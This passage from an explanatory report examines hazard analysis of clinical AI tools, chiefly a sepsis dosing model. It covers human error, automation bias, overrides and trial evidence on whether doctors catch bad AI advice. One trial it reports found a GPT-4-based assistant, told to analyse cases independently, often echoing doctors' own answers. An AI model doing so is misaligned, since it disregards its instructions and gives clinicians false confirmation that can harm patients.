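| 10% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 40% | 66.5% | 82.2% |
| 80% | 56.3% | 66.1% |

This is the best support so far for the 2023 team's decision to begin with BMI and missing values. The typical feature in the hypertension data was missing more than half the time, and the heart attack model did very badly when BMI was missing that often. The models differ, so the percentages don't transfer directly. The fall in performance is also surprisingly large for one feature among many, and the method of filling the gaps may have given the model misleading values.

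Ozturk connects missing values with poverty, since patients in deprived areas may have less access to care and so more gaps in their records. Imputation treats their gaps like anyone else's, and an overall accuracy figure would not show whether the errors fell mainly on these patients.

The thesis includes a test related to the resampling mitigation, but it balanced patients with and without heart attacks, not BMI ranges. Giving the rarer heart attack cases more weight in training produced the best result, ahead of duplicating them or removing other patients, with a reported accuracy of 99.48% and an F1 score of 0.9556. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. These two figures are hard to reconcile with the data, because together they imply that at most about 6% of the test patients had had a heart attack, compared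 with 10% of the patients in the study. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for any of the methods.

Ozturk also looked for bias by estimating how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Age, gender and ethnicity had little influence, which Ozturk took as a sign that the model has no strong bias. But low influence doesn't rule out strong bias, because if one ethnic group has heart attacks at a lower BMI than others, a model that ignores ethnicity will miss more of that group's cases. Comparing error rates between groups would be a much better check.

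For the main heart attack model, Ozturk avoided most of the missing values by dropping any feature with more than 10% missing. That cut-off looks sensible because, in the experiment, accuracy held up with 10% of BMI values missing but fell sharply with 20% missing. But Ozturk also removed patients who did not have regular yearly records. Some of them may be the patients the clinical expert had worried about in 2023, who miss appointments because they are ill with something else. In the earlier HAZOP's terms, this replaces "part of", where some values are missing, with "no", where a whole group is missing. Clinicians would still see those patients, but the model's training data would have included no one like them.

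## Which deviations involve the person acting on the advice?

Of the two detailed clinical studies, only the sepsis study lists mistakes by the people who use the tool. Ryan Conmy and colleagues begin their diabetes paper with the problem that clinicians may not know when to trust a prediction and when to override it, but their published table has no row in which a clinician chooses wrongly. The sepsis worksheets cover many mistakes by doctors and nurses, but have no entry for a doctor who rejects good advice or for habits that change over months of use.

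### Mistakes by doctors and nurses

Jia's thesis has separate worksheets for the doctor's final decision and the nurse's work. The table below lists the mistakes that begin at each of these steps and excludes errors carried over from earlier steps.

| Guideword | Doctor making the final decision | Nurse giving the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Makes no decision, for example because of workload | Does not give the drug, for example because of workload |
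| Commission | Orders a drug the patient doesn't need, for example after a misunderstanding at handover | Gives the drug to the wrong patient |
| Incorrect | Does not check allergies; does not check the current dose; accepts a wrong dose or a sharp change from the model, for example because of automation bias | Prepares the wrong dose, for example after a calculation error; adjusts the dose inappropriately |
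| Late | None | Gives the drug late, for example because of workload, or has to wait for the drug or for a line into a large vein |

Four of these mistakes can cause a sudden change in dose: the nurse's two dose errors, the doctor's failure to check the current dose, and the doctor's acceptance of a sharp change from the model. Jia and colleagues list a fifth, in which the doctor carries through a sharp change from the doctor's own first recommendation, but they set it aside because they did not analyse that recommendation.

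Staff can also cause several of the equipment and data problems on the list. Jia and colleagues point out that a pump failure may be a human error, since someone may have fitted the syringe badly. Someone may also have forgotten to add the drug to the saline, entered another patient's data or used the wrong units. At least nine of the 19 causes of a sudden change can therefore begin with a mistake by staff, and training doctors to resist automation bias would address only one of those nine.

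### Two failures at once

A doctor who accepts a sharp change can cause the hazard only if the model has recommended one. Jia and colleagues therefore describe this cause as a combination of a model failure and a human error. The SafeOPS team would have drawn this combination as an AND gate.

The list of 19 causes separates the five flaws in the model's design from the doctor's acceptance of the result, which obscures the fact that the flaws can affect the patient only if a doctor accepts the result. The five input-data errors also act through the model's recommendation. These ten causes therefore share one safeguard, the doctor's check, and a team that credited the check separately against each cause would count it ten times.

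If the laboratory results are wrong, the doctor's check may not catch the error, because the doctor may be reading the same results. The model recommends a dose that fits those results, and the doctor agrees with it.

The two failures are also linked, because improving the model may weaken the doctor's check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) reports that people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once and their shift is ending.

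As an invented example, suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose once in 100 times and doctors miss a tenth of these errors. One recommendation in 1,000 then leads to a dangerous order. If the developers make the model's errors ten times rarer and doctors stay equally alert, the rate falls to one in 10,000. But if doctors come to trust the better model and miss half of its errors, the rate falls only to one in 2,000. The system is still safer than before, but dangerous orders are five times as common as they would be with equally alert doctors.

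At the next step, the existing control is that nurses refer back to the doctor if they are concerned. This gives the doctor a second chance to notice the error, but it is not a fully independent check, because the doctor has already accepted the dose and may answer that the model recommended it.

### What the sepsis worksheets leave out

Jia's worksheets have no entry for a doctor who rejects a good recommendation. The closest is a cause the team set aside, in which the doctor first proposes a sharp change in dose. If the model then recommends a gradual change and the doctor goes ahead with the sharp one, the doctor has acted on their own mistake and rejected good advice. By setting this cause aside, the team also excluded the clearest case in which the model could have protected the patient from the doctor's mistake.

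*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* names automation bias and "algorithmic aversion" (the undue rejection of a tool's advice) as the core risks of people working with machines. An analysis can include such behaviour. For example, in a study of ambulance redeployment quoted in the review *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries*, researchers examined what happens when crews "disobey or delay" the tool's decisions.

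Advice to do nothing is also easy to miss. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019), in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, write that automation bias can lead people either to follow bad advice or to fail to act because the system did not alert them. The sepsis model can recommend no vasopressor for a patient who needs it, and a doctor may agree. Jia's worksheets would cover this as a wrong dose, so it does not appear among the causes of "no vasopressor administered". This gap matters because, as Challen and colleagues note, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

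A doctor may also gain false confidence from a model that agrees with them. Challen and colleagues describe a busy clinician who stops considering alternatives once a usually dependable system supports their diagnosis. In the sepsis workflow, a doctor who names a dose and then sees the same dose on the screen has little reason to look further. But the model learned from records of what clinicians did, so it may share some of their mistakes. Asking the doctor to commit first helps reveal when the model has changed their mind, but not when it has wrongly reassured them.

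The worksheets cover late decisions only when the delay begins before the final decision, for example because the model's output is late or missing. Jia considers delays in the model's calculations unlikely to matter much. Longer delays would probably come from people, such as a doctor trying to understand a surprising dose or a junior doctor waiting for a consultant to approve an override.

In Jia's analysis, a missing recommendation can also lead to no final decision, which is odd because the doctor has already chosen a dose. The hospital could tell doctors to use that dose if the model has not produced a recommendation within a few minutes.

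Jia records wrong-patient errors by the laboratory, the person entering the data and the nurse, but not by the doctor. A doctor covering several beds could read one patient's recommendation and write the order for another patient, and both doses might look normal.

The sepsis model gives a dose without a probability, so the doctor cannot misread a probability but can still take the advice as more certain than it is. Two doses may have almost the same score, but the doctor sees only the one with the higher score. Close scores are not necessarily a reason to distrust the model, since either dose may be suitable. It is more worrying when a patient is unlike almost anyone in the training data, because the model may score one dose well above the others on very little evidence. Challen and colleagues recommend that a tool give no prediction when its confidence is low. That would help only if the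 developers had a good measure of confidence, which not all machine-learning methods provide.

The diabetes tool has a related problem. It labels patients high-risk or low-risk, so a patient just over the line gets the same label as one far beyond it. The SafeOPS team worried that air traffic controllers might make a similar mistake by treating a forecast as a fact.

### Skills and attention over time

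A HAZOP worksheet usually describes one pass through the workflow, so it doesn't easily capture gradual changes, such as a doctor checking every recommendation in January and hardly any by June. Sujan and colleagues (2019) describe a study of how quickly attention can fade, in which researchers told 49 experienced drivers about the limits of a partly autonomous car and asked them to use it for a 30-minute commute for a week. By the end of the week, most of them were spending about 80% of the time on their phones or reading.

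A doctor who has to order a dose is more involved than a driver whose car steers itself, so the same decline may not occur on a ward. Still, the drivers in the study knew the car's limits, which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

Users' skills can also fade. Sujan and colleagues ask whether radiographers will lose expertise if they see only the images that an AI system selects for them. They add that developers often train and test such systems against human judgements, so a loss of skill could eventually make the training and test data worse.

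The sepsis workflow offers some protection because doctors have to choose a dose themselves before they see the model's. If a hospital later dropped this step, as Jia and colleagues suggest it could, doctors would lose that regular practice.

A team could include these slow changes by adding a node such as "doctors' checking after six months of use". They can then apply the ordinary guideword "less" to consider less frequent or less careful checks, and look for causes and controls as usual.

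### A worksheet for the final decision

The worksheet below is an invented example that applies the SHARD guidewords to the node "doctor makes the final decision after seeing the recommendation". The design intent is that the doctor compares the recommendation with the patient's condition and current dose, then chooses a dose for that patient in time for it to help. "Incorrect" has three rows because it covers very different mistakes by the doctor.

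| Guideword and deviation | Cause in the tool | Cause in the person or ward | Effect | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the doctor makes no decision | The screen stays blank, with no error message | An emergency calls the doctor away, and a colleague assumes the decision is complete | The patient stays on an unsuitable dose or gets no drug | After a set time, alert a named doctor, who decides without the tool |
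| Commission: the doctor changes a dose that needed no change | The tool presents every four-hourly recommendation as a new task | The handover leaves out that another doctor has just settled the dose | The patient's blood pressure becomes less stable | Show the last decision, its time and who made it |
| Early: the doctor decides before an important blood result arrives | The tool shows a dose without the age of the data behind it | The doctor wants to finish before the shift ends | The dose suits the patient's condition several hours ago | Show the time of each key measurement and any result still to come |
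| Late: the doctor decides after the patient has got worse | The tool gives a surprising dose and no reason | A junior doctor waits for a consultant to approve an override | Low blood pressure lasts longer | Let the junior doctor start a safe interim dose |
| Incorrect: the doctor accepts an unsuitable dose | The tool uses an old pump setting | The doctor is tired, and the tool has been right for weeks | The dose changes suddenly | Show the live pump setting and ask the doctor to confirm a large change |
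| Incorrect: the doctor rejects a suitable dose | The tool has made several obvious errors that week | The doctor expects more blame for following the tool than for ignoring it | The patient misses a better treatment | Review a sample of overrides and correct the errors that caused distrust |
| Incorrect: the doctor orders the dose for the wrong patient | The tool still shows the previous patient | The doctor has two records open | One patient gets the wrong dose and the other waits | Link the order to the recommendation's patient record |

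Several of these mitigations could cause deviations in other rows. Asking for confirmation of a large change takes time, so it could make an urgent decision late. It also adds to the number of prompts. *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Pool and Salmon, 2022) cites a suggestion that one professional in intensive care can face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. If the first sepsis model behaved on a ward as it did in testing, doctors would see the confirmation request at least once for about a third of their patients, and many would learn to click through it. With the safer, modified model, the figure would be about one patient in 12, so doctors would find it easier to take the request seriously.

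A better display could prevent some of the late decisions. When clinicians hand over a patient, they often use a fixed order such as situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A tool that shows only a dose gives only the recommendation. Sujan and colleagues (2019) ask whether handovers from AI systems to clinicians should have a similar structure. The sepsis tool, for example, might show that the patient's blood pressure has fallen over the past hour despite a dose of 0.04 before recommending 0.135, so that the doctor could check the reason as well as the dose.

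### When is an override a mistake?

A valve that opens when it should stay shut has deviated from its design intent, regardless of the consequences. A doctor's override of the model is harder to classify because the workflow exists partly to allow overrides. As with the runway-sequencing assistant, an override is a safeguard if the advice was wrong and a lost opportunity if it was right.

| What the doctor did | If the recommended dose was right | If it was wrong |
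|---|---|---|
| Checked it and followed it | The step worked as intended | The check missed the error |
| Checked it and overrode it | The patient lost a better dose | The safeguard worked, provided the doctor's own dose was suitable |
| Followed it without checking | The patient got a good dose by luck | The error passed to the nurse |
| Overrode it without checking | The patient lost a better dose | The doctor avoided the error by luck |

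Nobody knows at the time of the decision whether the advice is good or bad. With sepsis, specialists may still disagree afterwards. An intent such as "accept good advice and reject bad advice" is therefore of little use to a team, because no one could tell whether a doctor had met it.

The intent works better if it requires doctors to check the advice. Both actions in the bottom two rows are then deviations, even when the patient does well, and a hospital can look for them without first establishing the right dose. For example, it could measure how often doctors open the current pump setting before they decide. This is a rough measure, since a doctor can open the screen without thinking about what it shows.

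The drawback is that a doctor who checks carefully and still rejects a better dose has met the intent. The team has to record that possibility elsewhere, perhaps as an unclear on-screen explanation or a patient-level treatment failure. Otherwise the worksheet, though fair to doctors, would miss a way for patients to be harmed.

Doctors can also compromise. A doctor might first choose a dose of 0.04, see a recommendation of 0.27 and settle on 0.135. This is neither acceptance nor an override, so a count of overrides would misclassify it. The sepsis workflow allows a hospital to record all three doses, which would show how far the doctor moved towards the recommended dose.

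A nurse's adjustment can also be either a mistake or a safeguard. Jia lists inappropriate adjustment of the dose as a mistake, but a nurse who raises the dose gradually when the order was for a sudden increase may have prevented the hazard. If the worksheet does not specify which adjustments are appropriate, an investigator could treat useful judgement as an error.

Deviations that involve the person acting on the advice also raise the question of blame. Sujan, Pool and Salmon warn that clinicians may be less willing to trust and accept AI systems if they have to prove that they were not responsible for an incident. They also think staff need to know how investigators would use the system's records. A log of the doctor's first dose, the model's dose and the final dose would be excellent evidence about automation bias. It would also show who had ignored the model before a patient died, so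 a hospital should agree on rules for using the log before it starts keeping one.

### Workload and teamwork

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment and each other, have a broader objection to looking at one step at a time. In 2019, Sujan and colleagues argued that automation changes people's jobs rather than just replacing part of them. If AI saves nurses time in intensive care, the hospital may give each nurse more patients. A patient might then notice a loose needle before the system does but have nobody nearby to tell, even though every step in the workflow could still meet its intent. In the sepsis workflow, a nurse with less time at each bed would be less likely to notice that an ordered dose looked wrong.

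The tool may also add work. Sujan, Pool and Salmon give the example of electronic health records, because of which some emergency doctors reportedly spend more time on data entry than with patients. The sepsis model uses more than 40 facts and measurements about each patient. A hospital could transfer most of them automatically, but Jia lists staff workload as a reason why some may be missing or late. If staff had to enter them by hand, this would add to their workload and so to one cause of the tool's errors.

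The 2022 paper sets out eight principles from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a professional body, covering situation awareness (knowing what is going on), workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, teamwork between people and AI, training, relationships between people, and ethics. Two of these, workload and automation bias, appear in Jia's worksheets, as does a misunderstanding at handover. Jia gives workload as an example cause of five deviations, spread across data entry, the doctor's decision and the nurse's work. A HAZOP of the whole workflow can therefore include pressures that a test of the model alone would miss.

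Workload is listed separately for each of the five deviations, but a night when the ward is short of staff makes all five more likely at once. For example, a blood result is entered late, so the model uses an old one. The doctor has three new admissions and accepts the dose after a glance. The nurse who might have questioned it is at another bed. When each row is read separately, another person seems to be available to catch the error, but that person is busy for the same reason.

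A team could deal with this by collecting every row that shares a cause and asking what would happen if they all occurred during the same shift. It could also make the handover between doctors a node, with the intent that the next doctor learns the current dose, the model's latest advice and the reason for any override. These additions need people who know how the ward works. Jia and colleagues say that safe clinical machine learning requires human factors specialists, but they list none in the team that did the sepsis analysis.

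Even if a HAZOP covered the causes better, the resulting controls might not help. Sujan, Lounsbury and Pickup (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, describe the evidence that interventions based on finding and blocking errors improve patient safety as "mixed at best". They compared a method for predicting human errors with one for studying how everyday activities affect each other, applying both to the care of patients who get worse after surgery. The first kind of work aims to eliminate errors, and the second aims to help an organisation cope with changing conditions. Because the two can complement each other, the second could be added to a HAZOP. The mixed evidence is also a reason to be wary of giving staff more checks to perform.

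Hospitals could test some of these ideas with records they already keep. Jia notes that the database behind the sepsis model contains only clinical information and that data on shift patterns or stress on the ward would be valuable. A hospital could combine its staff rota with a log of recommendations and decisions to see whether doctors followed the model more often late in a shift or when they had more patients. More agreement at those times would not prove that doctors were checking less, because the mix of patients might also differ, but the hospital would know which decisions to review first.

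## Do safeguards that depend on the user work?

Intensive care doctors in a simulation said they would stop 83% of the dangerously wrong doses an AI system recommended, but also 29% of the safe ones. This is the most direct evidence about the sepsis study's main safeguard, the doctor's power to override the model. Both clinical studies also rely on explanations of the advice, and the sepsis workflow has the doctor choose a dose first. The evidence for these two safeguards is weaker and comes partly from experiments on diagnosis.

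### Stopping a dangerous dose

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested 38 intensive care doctors at Imperial College London. The simulated ward had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation with explanations, and the doctor could change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

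The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| Result | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| The doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
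| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose | 80 ml per hour | 40 ml per hour |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher rejection rate for unsafe advice, 92%, but this includes doctors who asked for a second opinion without stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice, though the experiment didn't include a senior colleague. Doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation, so some of these requests probably had nothing to do with spotting an error.

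Even 83% probably overestimates how often doctors would stop an unsafe recommendation on a real ward. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their unsafe doses were extreme, which may have made them easier to catch. The doctors had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the tool on new patients, and a third of its recommendations were unsafe. The researchers also asked them directly whether they would stop each recommendation, a reminder that a doctor on a night shift doesn't get.

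Stopping the recommendation didn't necessarily free the doctor from its influence. The researchers measured influence as:

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

For example, a doctor who starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. The doctor has clearly rejected 0.50 but has still nearly doubled the dose. Influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which is reassuring if a senior colleague is available.

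The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped also matters, because most advice from a usable tool would be safe. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of those 287 overrides would do no harm, since doctors given identical information about a patient initially chose widely different doses. As with the runway-sequencing assistant, counting overrides would not show how well doctors were checking the advice.

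The experiment also tested pressure from a colleague. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The sepsis study describes the nurse as someone who might question a bad order, but a nurse who trusts the tool could instead argue for one.

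Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose by comparing it with what they already had in mind. That comparison would not reveal that a plausible dose was based on an old pump setting, because the doctor would have to look at the pump again to find out.

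### Errors that look plausible

People do much worse in some experiments on diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, they were shown a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
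|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions were about as common as in the sepsis simulation, so their rarity doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a slightly wrong mammogram rating is harder to notice than a massive overdose. The radiologists also weren't asked separately whether the advice was dangerous. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a similarly poor result from general practice, where only 10% of 50 doctors correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

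Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the recommendations unchanged, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

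Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice had errors planted in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The error-free group also chose the correct leading diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%. The effect on the three altered cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the averages include the three unaltered cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the option to ignore the tool didn't protect the group as a whole. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly left doctors open to the errors.

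### Does an explanation help the doctor reject bad advice?

The sepsis team listed interpretability as a barrier between a sharp recommendation and the patient. This barrier works only if explanations make doctors more likely to reject bad advice. It isn't enough for doctors to like the explanations or find the tool more convincing.

The 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues tested whether explanations changed doctors' doses. It used the earlier sepsis model, the AI Clinician. In the experiment, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients described on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the inputs that mattered most. The list resembles the chart that the sepsis team made from its random forests.

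| Information shown | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are relative to the doses doctors chose without extra information, and only the two for AI were statistically significant. Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. Some doctors commented that the inputs it listed didn't seem physiologically plausible. This could have been a reason to distrust the advice, or the model could have found a real pattern that doctors don't normally use. The doctors couldn't tell which from the explanation.

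That experiment measured influence without separating safe from unsafe recommendations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) compared the two, using the 19 eye-tracked doctors from the sepsis simulation. The doctors' screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the model scored its chosen dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples.

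The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Every doctor saw the explanations, so the simulation could not show whether doctors would have stopped fewer unsafe doses without them. The doctors rated the explanations fairly useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings for each type did not match how often they looked at it. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on a satisfaction survey to show that its explanations work.

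*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a more favourable result, at least at first sight. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including the errors it naturally made, in one of three formats.

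| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

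Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation. They may have gained more from accepting correct advice than from catching errors, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it gave its reasoning. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was not significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

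The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. The result for ranked lists should still concern designers. Doctors normally use such lists to keep alternatives in mind, but when the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list adopted that choice in most cases.

Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of psychiatric drug choices in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor advice. Together, these experiments give little reason to count an explanation as a safeguard against a dangerous dose. Explanations may have other uses, such as helping a doctor accept a good but surprising recommendation.

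A warning about a particular recommendation may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the advice contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

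The traffic light has an advantage over an explanation because it shows a busy doctor which advice to check. But tests with planted errors may overstate its reliability. A second model can easily disagree with a mistake a researcher inserted, but it may repeat one the first model made by itself, especially if both were trained on similar material. A comparison with the live pump setting would avoid this problem for the sepsis tool.

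### Choosing before seeing the advice

Every doctor in the sepsis simulation chose a dose before seeing the recommendation, so the 83% figure applies to a workflow like Jia's. The simulation doesn't show that choosing first helped, because no group saw the recommendation before choosing.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 American doctors who gave their own answers before seeing those of a customised version of GPT-4 with 27 who saw the model's answers first. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, and both groups could discuss each case with the model before finalising their answers.

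The doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

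Committing first therefore did not improve decisions in this trial, and may have made them slightly worse. But the model alone scored close to 90%, so doctors who stuck to their first answers would usually lose marks. With a less accurate tool, doing so could protect patients. The trial had no planted errors and did not test this.

The trial does support Jia's main reason for early commitment, which was to measure the model's influence. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's preprint (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), reports that the commit-first doctors' initial answers provided the baseline score of 75%. After these doctors saw the advice, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Only the initial answers could reveal the 12 falls, which are close to what Jia calls negative consultations.

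The trial also exposed a new hazard. The commit-first doctors pasted their answers into the system with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not do so reliably. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent output in 48% of commit-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A doctor could take this agreement as confirmation when the model was partly repeating the doctor's own answer.

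The sepsis model receives measurements and past doses, so it should avoid this problem as long as the software never records the doctor's first choice as a dose already given. A hospital that replaced it with a language model that reads the whole patient record would need to be more careful, because the first choice could easily appear in the notes.

Doctors also have to follow the procedure. Six of the 43 doctors in the commit-first group did not always do so, even with a researcher available throughout the session. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded these six, the commit-first group took about a minute and a half longer per case than the AI-first group. Sepsis doctors already have to think about a dose, so the step might add less time for them, but those on a busy ward would still have a reason to skip it.

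### When an operator follows advice in a control room

A chemical control room shows another way the override can weaken. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a recommendation system for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Operators had a main display, detailed displays for six sections, and 80 alarms of different priorities, as well as nuisance alarms they had to learn to ignore.

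The system detects abnormal conditions and recommends actions using a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that also represents decisions and how a situation changes over time. Reinforcement learning then makes the recommendations more specific to the situation. The researchers compared this support with on-screen procedures that list the steps for dealing with each alarm. They measured participants' performance, workload, situation awareness and physiological responses. Participants came from a range of backgrounds and dealt with three kinds of fault.

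| Fault | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| The automatic pressure control in a tank fails | Adjust the nitrogen flow by hand to stop the pressure falling |
| The tank's main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce pump power while it takes over |
| Temperature control fails in the heat recovery section | Try adjusting the cooling water, call the supervisor when that doesn't work, then keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair |

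The recommendations improved performance and reduced workload, but they could also reduce situation awareness as operators became too dependent on them. Mietkiewicz and colleagues, who describe this as a trade-off, point out that two earlier studies of advisory systems for nuclear plants did not measure situation awareness. Those studies also reported benefits such as lower workload, but they could not have detected the same loss.

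An operator who has lost track of what the plant is doing can still reject a recommendation but has less basis for doing so. Suppose a pressure sensor sticks at a high reading while the real pressure falls, and the system recommends reducing the nitrogen flow. An operator who has been watching the pump and the nitrogen supply may realise that the pressure should be falling. One who has been following recommendations for an hour has only the system's account of the plant, which agrees with its advice. That operator would have to work out what the plant had been doing before they could find the error, and they might not have enough time.

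In all three scenarios, the fault was in the plant, not in the recommendations. Good performance under those conditions shows that operators benefited from following useful advice, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed bad advice. The fall in workload is ambiguous for the same reason. Operators may have spent less time on tedious searches through procedures, or they may have done less of the monitoring they would need for an override.

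The same could happen on a ward if a doctor started looking only at the recommended number, though choosing a dose first should make this less likely.

### Few clinical studies count overrides

Experiments like these can't show how often clinicians override a tool in ordinary practice, and studies of real use have provided little of that information. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) reviewed comparative studies of tools that clinicians had used in primary care, where a tool like the diabetes predictor might be deployed. They searched five databases up to June 2025 and found 11 studies, four of them experiments and seven quasi-experiments, such as comparisons before and after a clinic introduced a tool.

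None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. Only two specified safety outcomes in advance, and most of the safety information concerned technical malfunctions or side effects that patients reported. Naye and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all four experiments and as serious or critical in the others.

The missing counts make the results hard to interpret. The review found fairly consistent workflow improvements in structured tasks such as screening and referral, but limited and inconsistent effects on patients. A tool might have no effect on patients because its advice is poor, because clinicians ignore good advice, or because they catch its errors and carry on as before. These explanations require different changes, and comparing patient outcomes alone can't distinguish them.

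None of the experiments above tests the diabetes team's preferred mitigation, the conversation with the patient, because their patients were mannequins or descriptions. Most trials with language models don't test it either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks instead of unfolding consultations.

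### How many errors reach the patient?

The following calculation uses invented rates at which doctors catch hazardous recommendations, to show how much depends on the doctor. In testing, the modified sepsis model recommended at least one sudden change in dose for 8% of patients, compared with 35% for the original. The table shows how many of every 1,000 patients would receive the hazardous dose, assuming one hazardous recommendation per affected patient.

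| Hazardous recommendations that doctors stop | Modified model (80 affected patients) | Original model (350 affected patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 35 |
| 60% | 32 | 140 |
| 30% | 56 | 245 |

If doctors' catch rate with the modified model fell from 90% to 60%, the number of patients harmed or put at risk would quadruple, from 8 to 32. That is almost as many as with the original model at a 90% catch rate. Less careful checking could therefore cancel most of the benefit of the redesign.

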